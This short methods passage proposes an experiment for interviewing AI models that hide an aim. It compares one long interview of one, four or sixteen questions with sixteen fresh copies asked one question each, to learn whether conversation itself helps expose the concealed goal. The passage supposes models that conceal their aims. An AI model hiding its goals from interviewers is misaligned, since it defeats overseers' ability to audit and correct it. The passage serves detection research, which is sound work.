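Interviews with models that hide an aim need a separate test. Researchers could interview the same models with one, four or sixteen questions, chosen at random, and allow the same number of guesses at the aim each time. They could also put the same sixteen questions to sixteen fresh copies, one question each. If the single long interview revealed the aim more often than the separate copies did, the conversation itself would have helped, not just the larger number of answers.
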